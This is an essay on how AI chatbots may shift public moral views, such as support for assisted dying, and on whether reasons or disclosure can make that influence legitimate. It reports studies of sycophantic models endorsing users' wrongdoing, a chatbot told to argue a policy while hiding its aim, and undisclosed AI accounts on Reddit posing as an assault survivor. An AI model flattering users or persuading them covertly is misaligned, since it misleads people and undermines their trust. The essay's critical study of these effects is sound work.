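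Differences between models might provide the missing comparison. If one popular model favours patients' wishes more strongly than another, its users' views should shift further in that direction. Here too, users choose their models, and their political views may affect the choice. It is also hard to measure how strongly each model influences its users. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that models differ in how persuasive they are, with Claude models the most persuasive and xAI's Grok the least. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that a model's average leaning may not match its leaning on a particular topic, so a researcher who relied on the average could predict a shift in the wrong direction. In the imagined country, all three chatbots also lean the same way, which leaves little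 difference to compare.

### Spillover and AI-written answers

Even a well-designed comparison of chatbot users and non-users can mismeasure AI's effect on public opinion if users influence non-users. Suppose 10% of adults use a chatbot and become 4 points more supportive of assisted dying as a result. Their conversations with friends and relatives then make everyone else 1 point more supportive. The two groups differ by 3 points, which suggests a national effect of 0.10 × 3 = 0.3 points. The true effect is 0.10 × 4 + 0.90 × 1 = 1.3 points. If non-users instead reacted against what users told them, the comparison would exaggerate the effect.

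Randomly assigning individuals does not solve this, since people in the two groups may talk to each other. Researchers can assign whole towns instead, but they then need many towns, and people in different towns also influence one another.

AI can also distort the measurement of public attitudes. Suppose 60% of the public supports assisted dying, but 2% of people taking an online survey let a chatbot answer for them, and the chatbot always expresses support. Measured support rises by 0.8 points, four times the shift in the earlier calculation, without anyone changing their mind. This error is hard to spot because real persuasion by the chatbot would also move results toward the answers it tends to give.

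Researchers already take precautions against AI-written answers. In an online experiment in May 2026, *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) excluded people who failed any of three attention and bot checks, did badly on an automated test for human users, or switched browser tabs more than twice during a chat. These rules don't show how common AI-written answers are, and a respondent could get around the tab limit by using a chatbot on her phone. Face-to-face interviews largely avoid the problem but cost far more, which matters when a study needs hundreds of thousands of people.

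### An attempt to measure a whole population

The closest thing to a population estimate is a study of political discussion on Reddit. In *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026) analysed 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors in Reddit's largest political forum. They compared the change around ChatGPT's launch with the change around the same date a year earlier. To measure each author's political slant, they counted phrases that either Democrats or Republicans in Congress use more often than the other party, such as "gun violence" or "illegal immigrants".

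After the launch, liberal authors' comments became more liberal and conservative authors' comments more conservative. On average, the shift was large enough to move the median author on each side into that side's most extreme 30%. Hostility fell, even in comments that seemed to be human-written, which may be spillover. Wang and colleagues attribute the polarization to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user more than is warranted. Their evidence is that comments that seemed to be AI-assisted tended to echo the post they answered.

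These results concern what people posted, which may differ from what they believe. Someone who asks ChatGPT to polish a reply may post something more partisan than they would have written themselves, without changing their views. This explanation fits the finding that the polarization was concentrated among less active users, whose comments showed the clearest signs of AI assistance.

The method for identifying AI-assisted comments is also shaky. An automated detector gave the average comment only a 28.6% probability of being human, although nine of the twelve months studied came before ChatGPT existed. Wang and colleagues reply that random errors should average out over millions of comments and that their main results do not depend on sorting comments into human and AI-assisted. ChatGPT also launched three weeks after the midterm elections, and there were no midterms the year before. The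 researchers ran several tests to rule this out, but few Reddit users can have been relying on ChatGPT in its first three months, so an effect this large needs evidence from more than one forum.

If the finding is right, the influence of chatbots may not show up as a national shift. By reinforcing what their users already think, chatbots could push people in opposite directions and leave the average unchanged.

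Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that there is no evidence of AI persuading people outside studies. This lack of evidence counts against very large effects in one direction, since polls would probably have detected them. But it barely counts against an effect of 0.2 points, because nobody has run a survey that could have detected one that small.

### Words are easier to trace than values

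The nearest parallel is research on spoken English, which has some advantages over research on moral views. AI models overuse certain words, such as "delve" and "intricate". In written text, researchers often can't tell whether a person or a model chose the word. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, therefore examined 22.1 million words of mostly unscripted conversation from science and technology podcasts, with equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022.

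The 20 AI-associated words that appeared in the recordings became about 23% more common on a weighted average, while their synonyms showed no significant change. But the use of "surpass" more than doubled, "delve" did not rise significantly, and "realm", also thought to be typical of AI, became significantly less common.

Anderson and colleagues do not claim to have shown that AI caused the change. Many of the words were already becoming more popular before 2022, and nobody knows what would have happened without ChatGPT. People on technology podcasts are also unrepresentative, and may say "align" more often because they are talking about AI alignment. The researchers argue that a stronger causal claim would require following speakers over time and recording how much AI-generated language each one encountered.

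*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a larger study, covering about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks, that attributed the rise in such words to ChatGPT. The study used a synthetic control, a weighted mix of comparison series that tracked the affected series before the event, to estimate what would have happened without the event.

To test whether AI has spread a word like "delve", researchers can compare it with synonyms that AI does not favour. It is hard to see what the comparison would be for a moral view, such as the belief that patients should decide how they die, which people have long held for reasons unrelated to AI. Researchers can also count words in recordings from every week of the year, whereas most people rarely or never tell a pollster what they think of assisted dying. Since even the evidence on vocabulary is disputed, a confident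 claim about values would need much better data than anyone now has.

### Judging a change that nobody can attribute

People in the imagined country will disagree about whether chatbots changed the public's moral views or people changed them on their own. Pollsters can't settle the dispute, so a standard of legitimacy has to be usable even when no one knows whether AI caused the change.

Presuming the change legitimate until someone proves that AI caused it would make the standard nearly useless, because an effect too small to detect could never count against anyone. It would also give companies a reason not to look for such effects. The opposite presumption, that the change is illegitimate until someone proves AI did not cause it, would be worse. Nearly every moral change since 2022 would be suspect, including those that people reached through long experience or argument, and opponents of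 any reform could dismiss its supporters as people fooled by AI.

A better approach is to judge what can be observed: what models say by default, whether it is accurate and fair, and who chose it. Regulators similarly limit exposure to a carcinogen without tracing any particular tumour to it. The comparison is imperfect. Regulators have good evidence that the substance causes cancer, and nobody wants a tumour, but there is little evidence on the effects of model defaults, and a change in moral views may be welcome. Still, the comparison shows that exposure can be regulated without proof of causation in each case.

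Uncertainty about causes is a bigger problem for standards that depend on what people know about why they changed their minds. A woman who now supports assisted dying may sincerely say that her father's death convinced her. She may be right, or the way a chatbot described his choices may have affected what she took from his death. If it did, she can't approve or disapprove of that influence, because she has no way of recognising it.

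AI companies are best placed to reduce the uncertainty because they set their models' defaults. They could give randomly chosen users slightly different defaults and survey those users for years. But a company that did this without asking would be experimenting on its users' moral views.

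## Must a legitimate change come from reasons?

Even if nobody can say how far chatbots have moved public opinion, researchers can study how they move individual people. An old and attractive idea is that people should change their moral views only because of reasons. On a standard built on that idea, a change in someone's moral view is legitimate if it meets two conditions:

1. It came about because she took in considerations that bear on the question.
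2. It would not have come about if those considerations had been bad ones.

Suppose a woman opposes her father's wish to die until a chatbot explains that no available drug can control his pain. His pain is clearly relevant, so her change of mind meets the first condition. It also meets the second if she would have stayed opposed had a drug been available, but not if the chatbot's kind tone would have persuaded her anyway.

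That condition is too strict if it requires her to detect every falsehood, because it would then rule out relying on experts at all. If the chatbot had told her a convincing falsehood about the drugs, she would probably have believed it, as most people who aren't doctors would. A more reasonable condition is that she would not have changed her mind if the consideration had been bad in a way she could have noticed, for instance because it contradicted what her father's doctor had told her.

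The first condition isn't neutral between moral views. People who disagree about assisted dying often disagree about which considerations are relevant to it, since a believer may treat God's commands as decisive and a secular neighbour may treat them as irrelevant. But both would probably agree that a chatbot's friendliness is irrelevant to whether a patient may end his life.

Researchers can test whether a change in people's views came from reasons by removing the reasons and seeing whether their views still change. Participants in Krügel and colleagues' study changed their views about as much without an argument as with one. In Venerina and colleagues' study, participants changed their views much more when they heard a justification, although a poor justification might have worked equally well.

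Critics of AI influence worry especially about repetition, flattery and social proof, because each can change a person's moral judgment without giving them a better reason for it.

### Repetition

*The Moral Repetition Effect* (Effron, 2022) reports seven experiments in which 3,301 people rated acts such as sharing fake news, business misconduct and everyday offences. They judged an act less unethical, and less deserving of punishment, if they had already seen an identical description of it.

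Pillai, Fazio and Effron, in *Repeatedly Encountered Descriptions of Wrongdoing Seem More True but Less Unethical*, tested whether repeated exposure makes wrongdoing seem less unethical outside the laboratory. For 15 days they texted 607 people in the United States five news headlines a day. Some headlines falsely reported corporate wrongdoing, such as a cosmetics company harming animals, and participants saw these headlines up to 16 times. On the sixteenth day, participants rated how unethical eight of these wrongdoings and eight new ones were, on a scale from 0 to 100. The repeated wrongdoings scored 79.40 and the new ones 80.85.

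The effect grew with the number of views, but each additional view added less. Ratings fell by about 0.55 points each time the number of views doubled (0.80 points per unit of its natural logarithm).

Fading anger seems to be the main reason people condemned familiar wrongdoings less. In Pillai and colleagues' statistical analysis, reduced anger accounted for 0.97 points of a drop of about 1.4, and a sense that the act was less unusual accounted for another 0.25. This analysis can't prove causation, but Effron adds some experimental support. The effect disappeared when participants were told to judge by reason rather than emotion.

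Repetition also made the false headlines more believable, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. Participants rated repeated headlines 51.12 out of 100 for truth, compared with 47.33 for new ones. They therefore became slightly more confident that the company had harmed animals and slightly less troubled by the harm.

A sixteenth text about the same company contains nothing that the first did not, so this change fails the reasons standard. The later, calmer judgment may still be better, because people may be too angry when they first hear of a scandal.

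Neither study used a chatbot, and the shift in daily life was about half as large as in earlier laboratory experiments. Pillai and colleagues expect the effect to persist when the wording changes, as it would in conversations with a chatbot, but they have not tested this. It is also hard to predict which way repetition would push opinion on assisted dying. Opponents who kept reading about the practice might become less shocked by it, while supporters who kept reading about painful deaths might become less moved by them.

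### Flattery

Sycophantic answers can affect how people judge their own conduct. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do, and found that the models did so 49% more often than people did. They also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Commenters had decided that every one of these posters had, but the models endorsed the posters' behaviour 51% of the time on average. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, which are now old, so the rate may be different for current models.

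Three experiments with 2,405 people then tested the effects. In two, participants imagined being in the wrong in a dispute and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that did one or the other.

After the live conversations, people whose chatbot had endorsed their behaviour rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were also about half a point less willing to make amends, for example by apologising. The effects were larger in the imagined disputes, at 1.5 to 2 points for being in the right and 1 to 1.5 points for willingness to make amends. The endorsing replies were less likely to mention the other person's perspective, which may explain part of the difference.

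These experiments compared endorsement with criticism and had no neutral group, because participants often read replies meant to be neutral as mild approval. The results therefore don't show how much of the difference came from flattery making people more self-righteous and how much from criticism making them more contrite.

Flattery fails the second condition because the user would have received it even if she had behaved worse. The critical chatbot in the live conversations also fails it, because it was instructed to disapprove and had only one side's account of a private quarrel. Someone who apologised because of its criticism may have done the right thing, but the chatbot would have criticised her even if she had been blameless.

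### Social proof

Social proof means treating the fact that others seem to hold a view as a reason to hold it. Bocian, Gonidis and colleagues (2024), in *Moral conformity in a digital world*, asked 103 students in Poland to judge privately whether characters in 20 short stories were mainly good or mainly bad. One story described a woman who got a job because her father was a close friend of the boss. At least two weeks later, the students judged the same characters again after hearing three people who were secretly working for the researchers all give the opposite of the student's original answer. They switched their answers 43% of the time.

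In a second study, 138 students in Britain put on virtual-reality headsets and sat with three animated figures. The figures' answers appeared on a whiteboard as "good" or "bad", with no arguments. The students changed their answers 30% of the time when they believed people controlled the figures and 26% when they believed AI did, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Neither study had a control group. Each student faced a group that always contradicted their first answer, so any change of mind counted as conformity, including changes that would have happened anyway. Bocian and colleagues reply that moral judgments are fairly stable, with correlations of 0.6 to 0.7 over about a week in earlier research. But if yes-or-no answers split evenly and correlate at 0.65, then (1 − 0.65) / 2 = 17.5% change without any pressure. On that rough estimate, the AI figures may have caused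 only about a third of the switches.

Song, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, came closer to separating the effect of social proof from that of reasons. Their 93 participants discussed self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five AI agents. Each group of agents presented the same arguments, and only the number of agents dividing them up differed. When the agents disagreed with participants, those facing three agents moved 0.51 points towards the agents' view on a six-point scale, while those facing one moved 0.16 points away from it. Five agents did not move people significantly more than one did, perhaps because some participants resented the pressure.

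People who faced several agents felt more pressure to agree but did not report treating the agents' opinions as better evidence. One participant compared the agents to a high school clique. With about 30 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a modest effect on how people weighed the evidence. Its two topics were also not strictly moral.

Other experiments give mixed results on whether people follow AI more readily than they follow other people. In *Conforming to AI vs. humans*, Lee, Oh and Jeong (2026) showed 354 people in South Korea the same opinions, credited either to well-known AI services or to named individuals. Participants moved further towards the AI opinions, but the gap was clear only in tasks such as estimating how many blue shapes a picture contained. By contrast, *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (2026) found that people were less willing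 to adopt contributions from partners they believed were AI, though they were less reluctant when AI agents made up a large share of the group.

### Are other people's opinions reasons?

The philosopher Neil Levy would object that this account draws the line between reasons and other influences in the wrong place. His case concerns nudges, which steer people by changing how options are presented, without removing any option or making it much more expensive. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, he argues that well-designed nudges give people reasons, though many philosophers think that nudges bypass reasoning.

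One of Levy's examples concerns lung specialists deciding whether a patient needed a scan. When the decision was theirs from the start, 54% ordered one, but only 29% cancelled the scan when they learned that a colleague had already ordered it. The researchers saw an irrational bias towards leaving things as they were. Levy replies that another doctor's decision is evidence that the patient needs a scan. In his view, a default is often an implicit recommendation, and a majority's opinion is often evidence that the majority is right. People who follow defaults or majorities may be reasoning well, especially when they know little about the subject.

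This is a good objection to any standard that counts only arguments as reasons. Nobody can investigate every moral question alone, and it is not irrational to give weight to a wise friend's views. But an opinion is evidence only to the extent that it would have been different if the facts had been different. If a friend approves of 90% of the things you were right to do and 10% of the things you were wrong to do, her approval is nine times as likely when you were right as when you were wrong. If you began by thinking the chances were even, her approval should make you 90% confident that you were right.

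Now suppose a chatbot also approves of 90% of right actions but approves of 51% of wrong ones, roughly the rate that Cheng and colleagues found on the Reddit posts. Its approval is only 0.90 / 0.51 ≈ 1.8 times as likely if you were right as if you were wrong, so it should raise your confidence from 50% to about 64%. The approval is still evidence, but someone who trusts the chatbot as much as the friend is making a mistake. Agreement among Song and colleagues' scripted agents added no evidence beyond their arguments, because the agents would have agreed however weak the arguments were.

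Levy's objection is therefore a reason to revise the standard rather than abandon it. Social proof can meet the revised standard if the people or systems being followed are themselves responding to the merits of the question. This is hard to establish for a model's default behavior. For example, a user may reasonably assume that the consideration a chatbot mentions first is the most important, but the order may be an accident of training rather than a judgment about importance.

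In *Autonomy, Nudging and Post-Truth Politics*, Keeling (2017) replied to a paper in which Levy defended nudges that make people more receptive to evidence. Keeling imagines a choice with exactly two relevant pieces of evidence. Either one alone would favour option A, but both together favour option B. Someone who tells you only one of them deceives you without bypassing your reasoning, since they rely on it to get you to choose A.

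Something similar could happen to the woman whose father is dying. A chatbot might tell her that his pain is untreatable but not that patients with his illness often change their minds about wanting to die. She would be responding sensibly to a true and relevant consideration, and her new view could meet both conditions of the standard. Levy, in *Nudges to reason*, replies to Keeling that people can use any method of changing minds, including argument, to deceive. That is a fair defence of nudges, but it also means that a change can come from good reasons and still be objectionable, because someone else chose which reasons the person would hear.

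Parmer's *Nudges, Nudging, and Self-Guidance Under the Influence* (2023) adds that a manipulator may depend on people reasoning well. An insurance company that wanted to save money on end-of-life care could run a chatbot that gave patients only sound arguments for refusing treatment. Patients who weighed those arguments carefully would still serve the company's ends.

Another objection is that Levy's defence would excuse too much. In one imagined case, the staff of a prison cafeteria spray a thirst-inducing drug into the air because the prisoners drink too little water. The drug works best on the prisoners who are most dehydrated, and so have most reason to drink. The staff act on a judgment about what the prisoners have reason to do, and the prisoners' responses closely track whether they have that reason. If that is enough for a nudge to give someone a reason, the drug seems to give the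 prisoners reasons too. Yet most people would deny that spraying it treats them as rational. A defender of nudges must either find a relevant difference between nudges and the drug or accept that some interventions on the brain without consent respect a person's reason.

A moral version of the drug, a pill that reduced anger only at acts that did not deserve it, poses a problem for the second condition. People who took it would change their judgments only when there was good reason to, but they would not have considered any reasons. The first condition must therefore require that the person take in the consideration, ideally in a form she could examine and reject.

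### How often do arguments change moral views?

The more strictly one requires moral changes to come from reasons, the fewer pass. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt argued in 2001 that people usually reach moral judgments by quick intuition and look for reasons afterwards. In his best-known example, a brother and sister sleep together once, in secret and with contraception. Many people condemn them, and still do after an interviewer has ruled out every harm they mention. Critics reply that many of these people did not believe the act was harmless, and so had a reason to condemn it. Haidt accepts that people influence one another's judgments, but thinks arguments often do this by prompting new intuitions.

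Arguments can change some minds. In *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (2020), the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, Bradford Cokelet and Peter Singer assigned 1,332 university students to classes on either the ethics of eating meat or charitable giving. Afterwards, 43% of the students assigned to the meat classes agreed that eating factory-farmed meat is unethical, compared with 29% of those assigned to the charity classes. The students read a philosophical article, could watch a video and discussed the subject for 50 minutes, so it is unclear how much of the difference came from the arguments themselves.

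Vaisey and Kiley's panel data suggest that lasting changes of view are fairly rare among adults, and part of the rise in American acceptance of same-sex relationships came from younger generations replacing older ones. Younger people may have had good reasons for their views, but many probably grew up with those views and never had to be argued out of the old ones.

Suppose a man who disapproves of homosexuality works beside a gay colleague for several years and stops disapproving. He may have learned that his beliefs about gay people were false, which is an excellent reason to change his mind. Or he may have got used to what once upset him, much as participants in Pillai and colleagues' study got used to corporate wrongdoing. Probably both happened, and he may not be able to say which mattered more.

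A strict reasons standard would thus rule out many changes that people now regard as moral progress, and a change that failed it would not show that AI's influence is especially bad. The standard is more useful for comparisons. For example, researchers could test whether a bad argument is more likely to change people's minds when it comes from a chatbot than from a friend.

### Good arguments for opposite views

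Lyu and colleagues' experiments raise a difficulty that would remain even if everyone reasoned well, because the moral outlook a person adopts may depend on which chatbot she happens to use. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to hear arguments from a deontological chatbot or a utilitarian one, and the two groups moved in opposite directions. They did not test whether participants would have moved without the arguments. If the arguments caused all of this movement, each participant could truthfully say that serious moral reasons had persuaded her, but she could probably have said the same about the opposite outlook if she had met the other chatbot.

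Neither condition of the standard excludes this. The second concerns what would have happened if her reasons had been bad, but the alternative here was equally serious reasons for the other side. One could add a third condition, that she would have reached the same view after hearing both sides. But the result might then depend on which side she heard first or which argued more skilfully, and few people's convictions have ever had to meet that condition.

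Chance has always affected which moral arguments people hear, because nobody chooses their parents or teachers. But parents and teachers favour many different arguments, unlike the three chatbots in the imagined country.

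## Is it enough that the influence is disclosed?

If the woman whose father is dying knew a chatbot had given her only some of the relevant facts, she could ask for the rest. Many people therefore hope disclosure can make AI's influence acceptable. A company could disclose that the speaker is an AI, which way its answers lean, how they change people's minds, and how much they have shifted public opinion. In the imagined country, users know they are talking to a machine, but nobody has told them that the chatbot gives more weight to patients' wishes than they do, that the order in which it lists considerations may sway them, or that support for assisted dying might be lower without it.

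### Manipulation as hidden influence

Disclosure would matter most if manipulation depended on secrecy, and *Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum 2019) argues that it does. The paper defines manipulation as hidden influence on a person's decisions. In one of its examples, friends parade fine martinis in front of someone who ought not to drink. She can see what they are doing and weigh the temptation like any other consideration, so the decision is still hers. In another, her friends know she worries about her weight, and they post articles about the calories in alcohol where she is likely to see them. She stays sober, as she thinks she should, but her friends have manipulated her.

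The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that it is unclear how much has to be disclosed. A government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets does not also explain the psychology of fear. Susser and colleagues reply that it doesn't need to, because smokers correctly assume that health officials are trying to put them off smoking. If the alcohol industry had secretly paid for the pictures to get smokers to drink instead, that assumption would be false and the influence would be hidden.

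On this account, a model's default can be hidden even if nobody hid it. Someone who asks about her father's illness may assume the answer is balanced, and she can't check this from one conversation, because a slight lean shows up only across many. The default is less clearly manipulation, because Susser and colleagues describe a manipulator as steering people towards the manipulator's own ends, and the three companies in the imagined country have no aims for assisted dying.

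Klenk (2021), in *(Online) manipulation*, denies that manipulation has to be hidden. A guilt trip can be blatant and still manipulative. Klenk defines manipulation as careless influence, which is roughly influence by someone who doesn't care whether the method helps the other person see what reasons she has. If that is right, a company can't make a manipulative chatbot acceptable by disclosing what the chatbot does.

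Susser and colleagues would reply that if someone recognises a guilt trip but can't resist it, it is coercion, and if she could resist it but gives in, she has acted on a bad reason. This reply doesn't work well for flattery. A person can know that a compliment is insincere and still warm to whoever gave it. Nobody would call that coercion, and she may never have treated the compliment as a reason for anything.

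### Surviving publicity

Another argument for disclosure concerns power rather than manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005), Immanuel Kant held that an action affecting other people's rights is wrong if the principle behind it could not be made public. In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein apply a version of this test to governments, arguing that they should not adopt any policy they would be unable or unwilling to defend to their citizens. The companies in the imagined country would probably pass, because they could say openly that they give weight to what patients want, and many people would agree.

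The political philosopher John Rawls asked for more. His publicity condition says that principles of justice must not rely on some citizens' ignorance of them to succeed. Citizens must also be able to tell what the principles require and whether people are complying, at least in aggregate. We can see whether people in general drop litter, for instance, without watching each of them. Rawls was writing about the basic rules of a society, and a chatbot's default is not obviously one of those. But if the condition does extend to defaults that reach most adults, the three companies fail it, because users don't know about the lean and outsiders can't easily measure it. The condition can also be used to test the 12-point rise in support for assisted dying. If support would fall back once everyone learned how the chatbots had leaned, the change depended on people not knowing.

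The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick thought secrecy was sometimes right. If people openly accepted that lying is occasionally justified, they might lie far too often, so those who know better should perhaps keep quiet about it. A company could similarly argue that users would reject good advice if they knew it leaned toward a particular moral view. This is a real risk, but the argument assumes that the company's moral judgment is better than the public's, and the public can't dispute that assumption if it doesn't know about the lean.

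Eggleston (2013), in *Rejecting the Publicity Condition*, argues that the usual defences of such conditions fail. The philosopher G. A. Cohen objected to the demand that others be able to check compliance. If a husband says his back hurts too much to wash up, nobody can measure his pain to check whether he is doing his fair share of the housework, but fairness still requires him to make an honest effort. Cohen is right that a duty can be real even if nobody can verify that it has been met. But unlike a wife who can argue with her husband about the washing-up, a chatbot's users can't dispute a moral leaning they don't know about.

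### What labels and warnings achieve

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does very little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI had written it, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. The messages moved support by 9.74 points out of 100 on average. The AI label changed this by about a tenth of a point compared with no label, with a margin of error of just under two points.

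Some earlier research seemed to show that labels reduce AI's influence. *Persuasion with Large Language Models*, a 2024 survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments less persuasive when the researchers attributed them to AI. But people can call an argument weak and still be persuaded by it. *A moral Turing test* found that people agreed less with some kinds of moral judgment when they believed an AI had written them. The participants had to guess the source, however, so they may have guessed that AI had written the judgments they disliked.

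Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested a more informative disclosure. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that was instructed to argue for a policy and to conceal that it was doing so. Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points out of 100 without any disclosure, and by 13.1 with a prominent label like the one the European Union has designed for AI content. At least 98% of participants in every group knew they were talking to an AI, so the label gave them almost no new information. Support rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, which also saw the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim.

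This is the best evidence that disclosure can protect individuals, and it suggests people need to know which way they are being pushed. But the instructions revealed an attempt at concealment, which may have annoyed participants more than the position itself did. A notice that a chatbot "gives somewhat more weight to patients' wishes than most people do" would be much duller. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also warn that the effect may fade as people get used to such notices, and a regular user would see them hundreds of times. Even if the effect never faded, half the influence would remain, so if chatbots had caused the whole 12-point rise in the imagined country, a disclosure this effective would have left a rise of about six points.

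Warnings failed altogether in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a study that Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Across two experiments, 2,582 people wrote about questions such as whether the death penalty should be illegal, while an assistant that the researchers had instructed to favour one side offered to complete their sentences. Someone who typed "In my view" might see a suggestion that the death penalty is unconstitutional.

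Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* reports that participants who saw the AI's autocomplete suggestions ended up almost half a point closer to its position on a five-point scale than people who wrote without them. The shift appeared even among people who accepted none of the suggestions. About three-quarters of those who had the AI's help called its suggestions reasonable and balanced. The researchers warned some participants beforehand that the AI would be biased and told others afterwards that it had been, but neither disclosure reduced the shift.

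The suggestions had less influence when participants only read them as ordinary text. Williams-Ceci and colleagues infer that the assistant works partly by getting people to write the suggested views into their own essays. This may be why the warnings failed here when Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's disclosure helped. Their participants could argue with the chatbot, and those who had read the instructions did so more, but people finishing their own sentences have nobody to argue with. The failure of the warnings is also a problem for Susser and colleagues, who expect people to weigh an influence once they know about it. They could reply that the influence stayed hidden because a general warning doesn't tell people which of their thoughts the assistant prompted. That is plausible, but it means a company can disclose an influence without making it any less hidden.

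Warning people that a chatbot may flatter them has not clearly reduced its influence. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues had 2,610 people discuss a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that took their side. Some saw a banner throughout saying that the chatbot might validate them even when they were wrong. The banner made them trust the chatbot less, but it did not significantly reduce their belief that they were in the right or increase their willingness to repair the relationship.

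The paper's title draws too sharp a contrast. The sycophancy warnings lowered people's sense of being in the right by an estimated 0.08 or 0.09 standard deviations, depending on the wording, and lowered the chatbot's perceived objectivity by 0.11. These effects are nearly the same size, although only the one on objectivity was statistically significant. Ibrahim and colleagues had decided in advance that 0.15 was the smallest effect worth caring about. Their data can't rule out an effect of that size on people's sense of being in the right, so the warnings may have helped a little.

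Reducing an AI's influence is also not always good for the user. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, instructed ChatGPT to be truthful while trying to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the party they opposed, and the strongest version of this message reduced persuasion by 28%. A vaguer notice that AI models can be biased had significantly less effect. Democrats read that ChatGPT leaned Republican, and Republicans read that it leaned Democratic. Members of both parties became harder to persuade, although the two messages can't both be right about ChatGPT's overall lean.

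A disclosure can therefore make people resist good arguments along with bad ones. It might work better if it included how often the AI is wrong. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* found that, in a task with correct answers, such a warning reduced how much of an AI's bias people picked up. But nobody can give an error rate for advice on assisted dying, because people disagree about which answers are errors.

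### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025 it emerged that researchers from the University of Zurich had run an experiment using undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. According to The Decoder, the accounts posted 1,783 comments over about four months. Users award a symbol called a delta to comments that change their minds, and the AI accounts received 137, or one for every 13 comments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts posed as, among others, a survivor of sexual assault, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter.

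The researchers themselves eventually told the forum's moderators about the experiment. In an email quoted in eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users*, they apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI-generated comments but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it. The moderators made the experiment public in April. They objected that people did not come to the forum to talk to AI "or to be experimented upon", according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025). Reddit announced formal legal demands. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the researchers decided not to publish their results, and that the university stood by its approval of the study but gave the principal investigator a warning.

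The false identities made this worse than a missing label. A survivor's experience is evidence on a question about sexual assault, and here it was invented. Someone who changed her mind because of it may have had what looked like an excellent reason.

The experiment also seems to fail Kant's test, since the researchers could hardly have announced it and still fooled anyone. But a test that strict would also forbid a good deal of harmless secrecy, including surprise police raids. It is better to ask whether the general practice could be public. Police forces can openly say that they carry out raids, and researchers can openly recruit volunteers who agree to be misled temporarily and learn the truth afterwards. But the members of a forum whose rules forbid AI comments would have refused to let researchers experiment on them this way if anyone had asked.

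The moderators could justifiably object without showing that anyone had ended up with a worse opinion. Judging by the experiments on labels, the accounts might have earned nearly as many deltas if their comments had been labeled "written by AI", at least for comments that did not rely on a false identity. The users were still entitled to know that an AI had written the comments, because it was up to them whom they argued with.

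### Disclosure to the public

Disclosure can protect individuals during a conversation and allow the public to contest an influence. The experiments give little reason to think that simple labels protect individuals, and only moderate reason to think that specific ones do. They did not test whether disclosure helps the public object. A few attentive people can be enough for that, even if other users don't read the notice or resist the influence. On Reddit, a handful of moderators wrote one long post, and within days a university and a large company had to respond.

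If the three companies in the imagined country published which way their chatbots lean on assisted dying, most users would never read it. But a hospice charity, a bishop or a campaigner for patients' rights might, and any of them could publicly demand a change or defend the lean. The companies would then have to give reasons for a default that nobody had had to justify before. Disclosure would not guarantee that anyone could make the companies change the default, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's results suggest that politicians could exploit accusations of bias.

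A useful disclosure is specific enough for outsiders to check. Some developers publish the specifications they use in training, but these describe the behaviour a company wants, which may differ from what users get. Outsiders can question a model themselves, but its answers may not match the advice it gives users in conversation, as happened in Maier and colleagues' charity experiment. Only the company can see how its model answers real users.

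A report on a model's aggregate influence could cover a few dozen contested moral questions. For each, it would give the number of people who raised the question, which considerations the model tended to put first, and how this changed from one version to the next. It would also include how confidently the model answered, since *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that confidence and detail can affect what people believe afterwards. That study recommends measuring the direction and size of any change in belief, and the report would need to include these and how long the change lasted.

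A company could measure this much more easily than a pollster, who would need about 980,000 people per survey in the earlier calculation. With its users' agreement, it could randomly give them one of two defaults and survey only those who had discussed assisted dying. If the two defaults produced a difference of 2 points, the same lasting shift as in that calculation, the number of people needed in each group would be

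n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / 0.02² = 9,800.

Multiplying the difference by the share of adults who discuss the subject with the AI would give a rough national figure, leaving out any effect on the people those users talk to. No default is perfectly neutral, so the figure would measure the effect of one lean relative to another.

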